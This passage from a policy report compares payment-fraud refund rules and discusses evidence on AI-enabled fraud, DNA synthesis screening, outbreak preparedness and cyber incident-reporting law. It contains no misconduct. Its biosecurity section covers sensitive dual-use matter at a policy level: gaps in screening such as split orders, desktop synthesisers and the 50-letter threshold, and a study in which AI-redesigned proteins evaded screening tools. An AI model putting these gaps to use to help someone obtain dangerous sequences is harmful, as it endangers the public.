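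A British bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. It can't refuse for negligence, or charge the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rules don't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most payments between a customer's own accounts. They also exclude companies as large as Arup, so it could not have claimed a refund.

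Under Singapore's framework, a company must pay if it breaches any of a list of duties. A bank must, for example, send real-time alerts, let customers freeze their own accounts, and block risky actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital token for approving payments. A telecoms company must filter out texts containing known scam links and accept texts sent under an organisation's name only from authorised senders. These duties are specific enough for an investigator to check. But the framework doesn't cover payments that customers knowingly make, even if a fraudster tricked them into paying, so it excludes most scams that use a cloned voice.

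Australian law requires designated businesses to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government named banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms as the first sectors. Victims get no automatic refund and have to show that a company failed to meet its duties to get their money back.

The EU's rules will also make a bank pay if it fails to run proper fraud checks. They should also cover the teacher's advert, because anyone advertising financial services on the largest platforms will have to show that they are authorised to offer them. The refund duty had not begun by June 2026, when Seers wrote for Reuters that the UK was still the only country to require reimbursement for APP fraud.

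### One loss of £10,000

If the teacher is British and his bank charges the full excess, it refunds him £9,900. The receiving bank pays half of that, so he loses £100 and each bank loses £4,950. If he counts as vulnerable, he gets back the whole £10,000 and each bank pays £5,000. Under the PSR's *Policy clarifications*, the banks share any stolen money recovered after the refund in the same proportions. Recovering £1,600, the average share, would reduce each bank's loss from £4,950 to £4,150.

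In Singapore, the teacher would have no claim under the framework because he approved the payment himself. To see the order in which the framework assigns responsibility, suppose instead that he receives a text that seems to come from his bank. He follows the link to a fake website and enters his login details, which criminals use to take the equivalent of £10,000.

| Who failed | UK: the teacher's transfer | Singapore: the theft after the text |
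|---|---|---|
| The customer's bank | Customer £100, each bank £4,950 | Bank £10,000 |
| The telecoms company | Customer £100, each bank £4,950 | Telecoms company £10,000 |
| Both of them | Customer £100, each bank £4,950 | Bank £10,000 |
| Only a platform | Customer £100, each bank £4,950 | Customer £10,000 |
| Nobody | Customer £100, each bank £4,950 | Customer £10,000 |

In Britain, the same parties bear the loss whoever was at fault. Refunds are quick because nobody has to investigate fault, but social networks and telephone companies lose nothing, however careless they were. In Singapore, a telecoms company that fails in its duties can bear the whole loss, but it pays nothing if the bank has also failed in its own.

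In Australia, once the duties apply, the teacher could complain about the bank, the telephone company and the social network together. If all three had broken their duties, they would share the cost of compensating him, but the law doesn't fix each one's share. In the EU, he would get an automatic refund only if the caller had posed as his bank. In that case, the bank would pay him £10,000 and could then recover it from the social network if somebody had already reported the advert and the network had left it up. If only the telephone company had failed, the bank would bear the loss.

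If a platform is liable only for fraudulent adverts that have already been reported to it, nobody has to prove what it should have noticed. But criminals can post new adverts quickly, and the platform may owe nothing for losses that occur before each one is reported.

UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute, which would save its members money. Its data gives it a reasonable case. In 2025, 66% of cases and 32% of losses began online, while 17% of cases and 28% of losses began with a call or text. The consumer group Which?, which has no such financial interest, also blames technology companies for letting fraud go unchecked on their platforms. But the figures rely on what victims remember, and nobody could establish where 24% of the losses began, up from 4% in 2022. Dividing each loss according to where the scam started would therefore cause many disputes.

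### What happened to losses in Britain

The official evaluation and the banks' own figures seem to contradict each other.

| Measure | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Value of instant-payment scams, by date of payment (Frontier Economics) | 2023 level | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Value of all APP fraud, by date the bank closed the case (UK Finance) | £459.7 million in 2023 | £576.4 million in 2025 |
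| Share refunded by banks, instant payments (Frontier Economics) | 54% | 65% |
| Share returned to victims, all APP fraud (UK Finance) | 62% in 2023 | 61% in 2025 |

The different dates explain much of the gap. Victims of investment scams take about 18 months on average to report them, according to a claims company's figures, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rules took effect. Frontier Economics avoids this problem by counting only scams that victims reported within six months. This makes its comparison fair, but the comparison can't yet show whether long-running investment scams have fallen. Investment scams accounted for £221.5 million of the losses in 2025, more than any other type.

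The refund rates also measure different things. UK Finance's rate includes payments abroad and by large businesses, which the rules don't cover. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their losses in the first 18 months, but this excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. Of the roughly 438,300 claims, 301,500 qualified. Frontier Economics estimates that individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, although poor record-keeping explains some of that range.

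The best evidence that liability changed behaviour comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. This would make sense if the firms with the most to lose tried hardest. But unusually bad figures often improve by themselves, and some of these firms were probably catching up on basic controls anyway.

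The rules covered every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported that scam losses in the country fell from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, before the new Act passed. Losses can therefore fall by a quarter without compulsory refunds, and some of Britain's improvement might have happened anyway.

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rules.

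The firms' extra costs were between £44 million and £56 million a year, compared with the £73 million fall in fraud. If Frontier Economics adds its estimate for scams not yet reported and attributes the whole increase in payments abroad to the rules, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. It still considers the rules worthwhile because it thinks fraud would probably have grown without them, partly through AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The PSR plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

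### How much of the fraud uses AI

Nobody knows how much fraud uses AI. British banks record whether a criminal posed as a police officer or sold a fake investment, but the published figures don't separate out cases that involved AI. Victims often couldn't tell the banks, because someone who hears a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned, and a well-written scam email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

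City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports UK Finance's view that AI has made it easier to become a scammer. In a foreword to the annual report, two companies that sell fraud detection say scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025. Neither statement shows how many scams used AI or how many would have failed without it.

The types of fraud in which a cloned voice should help criminals most have shrunk. Losses to criminals posing as the police or the victim's bank fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. Losses to criminals impersonating a company's boss were £5.6 million in 2025, less than half the 2024 total. Telephone banking fraud also fell by more than half, and UK Finance says voice-recognition software still works well there, though fewer people now bank by phone.

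These falls make it hard to argue that voice cloning already causes most British losses. It could still be causing harm, because better warnings may have reduced losses by more than better fakes increased them. Criminals may also be using AI more in investment scams, which rely heavily on adverts and where losses rose by 40%. A single successful fraud can also change the totals a lot. The Arup fraud cost more than three times as much as all the boss-impersonation cases that UK Finance recorded in 2025 combined.

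### Do refunds make people careless?

Someone who expects a refund may take less care before paying, which is partly why the PSR included the excess and the cap. So far there is little sign of this problem. Banks have rejected about 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and the share was 2% in early 2026.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove even when they suspect it. Banks also apply the test very differently: one firm used it to reject over a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. A January 2025 survey is more convincing. It found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rules, and a refund can't make people careless if they haven't heard of it. This may change as more people learn about the rules, although they would still have a reason to be careful, since a refund doesn't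 remove the shame and distress that many victims report.

A few firms suspect that more customers are inventing scams to claim refunds. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but that figure doesn't include false claims that banks refunded.

### Do the checks block honest payments?

Fraud is rare among payments, so even an accurate check stops many honest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 payments in a million are fraudulent. A check that catches 80% of these and wrongly stops 0.1% of honest payments will stop 80 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones. That may be acceptable if the bank releases an honest payment after a short call, but it is much worse if the hold lasts three days and someone loses a house purchase.

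Frontier Economics found that British banks had added delays and questions mainly to riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad. Use of instant payments kept growing, and Frontier found little evidence of wider harm. But it had no figure for legitimate payments that banks stopped, so it left this cost out of its calculation. It also heard concerns that firms might drop customers they consider risky.

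Banks have a financial reason to be too cautious. A British bank that lets a £10,000 scam payment through may lose £4,950, whereas the customer bears most of the harm when the bank stops a legitimate payment. The Payment Systems Regulator could counter this by publishing how many legitimate payments each bank delays, and for how long, alongside the refund figures it already collects.

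## DNA suppliers, laboratories and public health agencies

A company that sells made-to-order DNA faces the same kind of decision as a bank looking at a suspicious payment. Nearly all its customers are honest and want quick service, and it may know little about a new one. But while a bank's mistake may lose a customer their savings, the DNA company's could make people ill in countries where it has never sold anything.

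AI models can help people design biological material, but somebody else has to make it. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The viruses infect bacteria, and scientists had to build them in a laboratory.

Most laboratories buy long stretches of DNA. They send a supplier a text file written in DNA's four-letter code, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still see this step as the main point for stopping a dangerous design from becoming real. Companies that make general AI models can't check the orders because they never see them. The buyer may also have used an open-weight model, or no AI at all. In 2006, long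 before such models existed, a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not checked the order properly.

### From a text file to a parcel

In *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) compared American, British, industry and international guidance and found that, under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. When a university researcher first orders a gene, for example, the supplier begins by checking that her email address works and matches her university, looking for her name on government watchlists and finding the delivery address on a map. Even these simple checks can wrongly cast doubt on honest customers. Some share a name with someone on a watchlist, and suppliers told Carter and colleagues that genuine researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often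 use personal email addresses.

Software then compares her sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA that could help someone make a dangerous organism or poison. If it finds none, as happens with most orders, the supplier makes the gene and ships it.

A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous. Vaccine developers need pieces of viruses, and dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. Some tools therefore rank genes with routine functions in the cell as less concerning than genes from viruses that could start a pandemic.

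After a match, the supplier asks the researcher for evidence that she has a good reason to want the sequence. She might send her publications, a government permit or the signature of her university's biosafety officer, who oversees work with dangerous organisms. The supplier also asks what she will use the DNA for, though many customers write only "research purposes". Some excellent laboratories have no formal approval process, so IBBIS, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, designed its supplier forms to allow other evidence too. Two of the paper's three authors worked at IBBIS when it came out.

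Next, a member of the supplier's staff weighs the match against this evidence. The job takes broader knowledge than most biologists have. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess an order containing DNA from several unrelated microbes, and gained "new appreciation" for the people who do this every day.

Finally, the supplier fills or refuses the order, and reports it to the authorities if it looks suspicious. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of work in which suppliers detect suspicious orders and governments investigate whether a criminal is behind them.

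Screening software does well on clear cases. NIST, the US standards agency, sent the developers of several tools a test set without the answers, and every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. Results vary more between tools on harder cases. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* reports that four screening systems sorted 1.1 million sequences, including some from close relatives of controlled pathogens, and classified a little over 80% of them the same way. The tools differ partly because their developers never agreed on what counts as a sequence of concern, so two careful suppliers can reach opposite decisions about the same order.

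### Why suppliers screen too little

Cost is a major barrier to screening, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, which cites a figure of £0.95 per order for checking that buyers of gene-length DNA are legitimate. At that price, a supplier with 200,000 orders a year would spend £190,000 a year on checks. Almost all of the benefit goes to the public, and competitors that skip the check can charge less.

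Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. He adds that suppliers that skip it may win the order instead, and he wants Congress to make screening compulsory. Such a law would benefit his company by raising its cheaper rivals' costs, but those higher costs are also why it would work. One careless supplier can undo the efforts of all the others.

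Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. The protocol makes it harder to find a lax supplier among the members, but it doesn't bind companies outside the group. In 2024, smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently.

Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so if a customer divides an order among several suppliers, none of them sees the whole. Suppliers could pool their data to look for split orders, but customers expect them to keep valuable designs secret. Mehta and Hopkins add that distrust between the United States and China makes it harder to share warnings about suspicious buyers.

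A desktop synthesis machine prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so there is no supplier to check the order. The check then has to happen in the machine, which can send each sequence to a screening service and print only after the service approves it. A manufacturer has little commercial reason to add this feature if laboratories prefer machines without it. Monrad and colleagues (2026), at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

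Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted screening for years, also acknowledge that it is becoming harder. Laboratories have got better at joining short pieces of DNA, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and AI agents may expose weaknesses in current checks. They are working on checks for shorter pieces, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. This is a reason not to rely on screening alone.

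### Which rules are binding

The US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 a White House framework made screening a condition of federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. Companies were largely responsible for confirming their own compliance.

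President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, which left suppliers unsure what to prepare for. Under the old timetable, suppliers had to start flagging sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared.

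The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main duties. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more letters with a tool that NIST has tested. The tools' operators must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New desktop machines must block any job that an approved tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

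NIST will also try to get test orders past suppliers and screening tools, which should reveal much more than a supplier's own assurance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA.

NIST may not have the staff for all this work, because the policy makes its duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would come, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he thought the 50-letter minimum left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover desktop machines already in use. It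 encourages manufacturers to buy those back but doesn't require them to.

The biggest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen them all because running two systems is awkward, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen.

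| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy NSTM-6 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business | NIST tests tools and suppliers; funders can withdraw money | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis suppliers | The Commerce Department would write the rules | Not yet law |
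| UK screening guidance | Nobody | Nobody has powers to enforce it | Published in October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Member states, through audits and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| Export controls in more than 50 countries | Suppliers that send controlled sequences abroad | National export authorities | In force |

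In most countries, a supplier risks a penalty only for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence. China has no national screening guidance, although its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the industry consortium. A New Zealand bill would require screening, but a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms has stalled it.

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the US Senate bill in January 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Both will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027 unless they pass first, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill for the new Congress. The bills have unusual support. In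 June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leading American DNA makers, signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It calls for compulsory screening, none of which the AI companies would have to do themselves.

A screening law covering all sales to Americans would also affect foreign suppliers. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign companies would screen to keep their American customers. NSTM-6 will reach far fewer orders, since drug companies, which are among the biggest buyers, mostly spend private money. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that compulsory screening may favour large suppliers, which can afford it more easily. Cheap screening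 services that any supplier can use would reduce that problem.

### How developers repaired their screening software

Screening software also has flaws, and the best-known case shows that its developers can fix them together. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) found that screening tools missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, made none of the redesigned proteins, so it didn't show that any would be dangerous.

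The researchers treated the problem like a software vulnerability. They privately told the developers of screening tools about it and worked with them on updates, which the developers sent to suppliers before the paper appeared. Before the updates, one tool missed more than three-quarters of all the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, the updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. The two figures can't be compared directly, because they cover different sets of sequences and only the second is averaged over several tools.

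The published paper left out the details that could help someone repeat the work for harmful purposes. IBBIS holds those details and shares them with applicants after checking who they are and why they want access. This lets other scientists check the results, but it depends on IBBIS judging applicants well, as DNA suppliers must judge their customers.

Coordination was fairly easy because there are few screening tools and their developers know one another. An update to one tool can protect every supplier that uses it. But the developers will need to repeat this work as AI design improves. As Hindustan Times points out, somebody has to fund regular updates and make sure suppliers install them.

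### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

Someone who obtains the right DNA still has to do difficult laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in February 2026, to find out how much AI helps with this work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

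In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is roughly four people against five, too small a difference to support a conclusion by itself. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A huge effect on beginners therefore looks unlikely, at least with those models, but a moderate one is still possible.

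Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models may give better advice, so bad advice is a less reliable obstacle than a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Many people had assumed that beginners fail mainly because they lack that skill. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial also didn't test people with scientific training, who can spot some of a model's mistakes and may gain more from it.

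### Defences that work whatever caused the outbreak

Even perfect screening of synthetic DNA wouldn't stop every outbreak. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch, and calls screening only one of many measures. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

Such measures have to start early to do much good. If infections double every four days, a health agency that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner can act when only an eighth as many people have caught the disease. Agencies can gain time by testing wastewater, because infected people often shed a pathogen's genetic material before they see a doctor. Staff at a treatment plant send a sample to a laboratory, where a routine test can detect only pathogens chosen in advance. Sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in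 the sample, costs more but can also reveal new pathogens.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funds and coordinates a national wastewater network, which state and local health departments run with utilities collecting the samples. The CDC also pays private companies to test volunteers arriving at airports and wastewater from aircraft. A city that finds an outbreak early may suffer cancelled visits and closed businesses while other cities gain time to prepare, which is a good case for national funding. But a positive sample doesn't show who is ill, and it is useful only if the health department has people ready to investigate.

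Clean indoor air reduces the spread of airborne diseases even before anyone has identified them. Building managers can bring in more outdoor air, filter the indoor air or install ultraviolet lamps that kill microbes near the ceiling. Suppose an infected pupil gives each classmate a 20% chance of catching a disease during a school day. If the air mixes evenly, doubling the supply of clean air halves the amount of virus each classmate breathes in, and the chance falls to about 11%. The extra clean air gives less protection to a classmate who is close to the infected pupil, such as when the two are whispering to each other.

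Landlords, employers and school authorities pay for this equipment, but much of the benefit goes to visitors and their families. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard in 2023 for how much clean air a building should supply during an outbreak. It is voluntary unless a government writes it into a building code, so most owners have no duty to meet it.

Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, protect people who can't stay at home, such as nurses and the operators who keep water and electricity running. Hospitals buy enough for ordinary use and keep few spares, because storage costs money and disposable masks expire. The US health department runs a national stockpile funded by Congress. It handed out tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Reusable respirators with replaceable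 filters would last longer, though staff need practice in fitting and cleaning them.

Vaccines take the longest to arrive. Britain authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international body funded by governments and charities, wants to cut that to 100 days by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. Private companies would still make most doses, and regulators would have to agree beforehand how to test a new vaccine quickly.

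No company can count on selling a vaccine against a virus that may never appear, so governments have to pay for much of the early research and for factories that can switch to a new product. Governments can also withdraw this support quickly. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign within days of seeing a new virus's genome.

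## Guidance, legal duties and the question of who is in charge

Governments can choose how hard to push for almost any defence. To get a pump controller off the internet, for example, they could advise the water company to disconnect it, make disconnection a condition of the company's licence, or order the company to do it. In the United States, most building owners can ignore the voluntary standard for clean indoor air, but a university that buys DNA from an uncertified supplier will soon risk its federal funding.

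### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | Example | What it can compel | Who checks | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The UK NCSC's warning about flaws in PHP | Nothing | Usually nobody | Hours or days |
| Public pledge | UK Cyber Resilience Pledge | Nothing, though a signatory that breaks its word may look bad | Investors and customers, if they ask | Announced in April 2026, with a formal launch planned for later that year |
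| Purchasing condition | Cybersecurity clauses in US defence contracts | Protecting military data and reporting incidents within 72 hours | At first mostly the contractors themselves, now increasingly outside assessors | Six years from announcing independent certification to putting it in contracts |
| Licence condition | Cybersecurity plans at US nuclear plants | Following a plan that the regulator has approved | The regulator's inspectors | Rule issued in 2009; plants finished the work around 2017 |
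| Statutory duty with fines | The EU's NIS2 directive | Security measures and incident reports | National authorities, through audits and inspections | Proposed in 2020; in force in the Netherlands from August 2026 |
| Direct order | US orders to pipeline operators in 2021 | Specific steps by a set date | Government inspectors | Three weeks |

The pipeline orders came unusually quickly for binding rules. On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to name a contact who could be reached at any time. It could do this because Congress had given it emergency powers after the attacks of September 2001. A second order in July listed technical measures, and operators complained that some didn't suit pipeline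 equipment. A year later the TSA rewrote that order to set goals and let operators decide how to meet them. Drafting most of an order before an emergency, with operators' help, might avoid such mistakes.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a similar power. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that in a major incident the Secretary of State could direct regulators and organisations to take specific steps, such as monitoring more closely or temporarily isolating a network.

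Licence conditions suit nuclear power because the United States has fewer than 100 reactors and the regulator can shut one down, but no government can credibly threaten to close a town's only water company.

Purchasing conditions affect only organisations that want to sell to the government. Military purchasing conditions, for example, don't reach a small water utility, because it sells nothing to the military. A government can also restrict what utilities buy. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that ministers might ban essential services from buying from risky vendors.

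### The main legal duties in December 2026

| | EU: NIS2 | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | US: CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, and some smaller ones | Operators of essential services, large data centres, medium and large IT service providers, and suppliers that regulators designate | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, under the proposed rule |
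| First report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Later reports | Within 72 hours, then a final one within a month | Within 72 hours | When there is new information |
| Ransom payments | No separate report | No separate report | Within 24 hours of paying |
| Duty to protect systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though countries may set more | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None for failing to report |
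| Position | In force in some countries long before others | Reporting duties still need secondary legislation | White House still reviewing the final rule in mid-November |

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country had to turn it into national law, with a deadline of 17 October 2024. Belgium met the deadline, but the next month the European Commission began legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing it. The Dutch law came into force 22 months late, on 15 August 2026, and covers about 8,100 organisations plus government bodies, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). In the meantime, a company that NIS2 had newly brought into scope could have legal duties under it at an office in Antwerp but not at one in Rotterdam, even if both offices used the same network.

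Countries also applied the EU's previous directive unevenly. A 2019 Commission review found that some had identified only a few dozen essential operators, while one had identified more than 10,000. NIS2, which replaced it, covers organisations mostly according to their size and sector. This leaves less to national choice, although countries can still decide whether to include local government.

The government's *Incident reporting* (2025) describes a serious gap in Britain's 2018 rules. Operators have to report an attack only once it disrupts the service. An intruder could control a water company's network for months, and the company would have no duty to tell anyone until the pumps stopped. Even then, it would have to tell only its regulator, which would inform the NCSC. Under the Bill, successful break-ins would be reportable if they were likely to have a significant impact, and the first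 notice would go to the NCSC and the regulator at the same time. Service providers and data centres would also have to warn customers who were likely to have been affected.

The Bill's wider scope is based on the routes attackers use. It includes data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt and companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from household appliances, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026). It also includes firms that run other organisations' IT because, as a minister told the Lords in a debate published by Westminster Brief, they have "deep access into their customers' systems".

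The Bill nevertheless leaves out retailers and car makers, which suffered the most damaging recent attacks on British companies. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, Marks & Spencer lost about £300 million in profit, and Jaguar Land Rover closed its factories for more than a month while the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep it and its suppliers going. The Bill might still have helped Marks & Spencer, because attackers reportedly got in through another company, and the Bill would regulate many IT suppliers.

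Food is also outside the Bill. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that a minister had to explain this choice to MPs by letter in July. That autumn, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems in French and Belgian supermarkets, some to a target of 50°C, and food spoiled, according to Legal 500's *Hacked Refrigeration Systems* (2026). NIS2 does cover car makers and food wholesalers.

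The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The Act's main duties depend on a rule that CISA has to write. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed the Act's deadline for the final rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of CISA's parent department. CISA also missed its September target, and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the Act.

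The estimate of 316,000 organisations comes from Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies have complained that the proposal reaches too far. It relies on sector descriptions that date largely from 2015, and officials did not write them to decide who must obey a law.

Under CIRCIA, CISA can demand information from a company that doesn't report an incident and eventually go to court, but it can't do either to a state or local government. The proposed rule covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and local governments own many of those. A town whose pumps were attacked would therefore have a duty to report, but CISA couldn't enforce it.

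### Several reports on one attack

Suppose a listed American company that makes aircraft parts for the military and runs a power station finds an intruder in its network. It must tell the defence department within 72 hours. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, it will also have to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred. It must also inform investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding that the incident is important to them, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. If it pays a ransom, it must file another report within a day.

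Each report uses different definitions, and the people who can answer its questions are usually busy trying to get the intruder out. A US government review in 2023 counted 45 federal reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making CIRCIA's rule fit with them, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has already reported the incident to another agency that has agreed to share reports with CISA. How much this helps depends on how many agencies sign such agreements.

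Britain has 12 regulators for its essential services, according to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus*. If an intruder used an IT company to reach a hospital, a data centre and an electricity supplier, the Bill could require all four organisations to report to different regulators, each of which might see only an isolated incident. The NCSC should be able to connect the incidents, because it would receive all four notices and each 72-hour report must state whether an incident at another regulated organisation caused the one being reported.

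### A water utility that Washington cannot order about

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told American states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, relying on a new interpretation of an existing law on safe drinking water. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry groups including the AWWA. A court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The attack on the water system at Aliquippa came the following month. The AWWA now supports national minimum requirements, so its position after the 2026 attacks looks like a real change of mind.

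The states had serious objections to the policy. They and the utilities would have paid for the inspections, and the agency had skipped the usual process that lets those affected comment on a new rule. Inspectors trained to look for contaminated wells also may not know how to check a firewall. However, no state was required to replace the policy with one of its own or any other measure.

One federal duty survived. Since 2018, water systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare an emergency plan. Fewer than a tenth of the country's public water systems are that big. More than 70% of the covered systems that the EPA inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 had broken the rules, for example by leaving out parts of the assessment.

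### Who leads in the United States

Executive Order 14409 divides the defensive work among several federal bodies. The text in the Federal Register gives the four most involved these roles:

| Body | Main role | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | Can't make anyone install a patch |
| CISA | Issue directives to civilian agencies and help local operators get tools | Its directives don't bind private companies or local utilities |
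| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which AI models count as covered frontier models | Uses a secret test |
| National Cyber Director | Advise or coordinate on most of the civilian work | Leads none of it |

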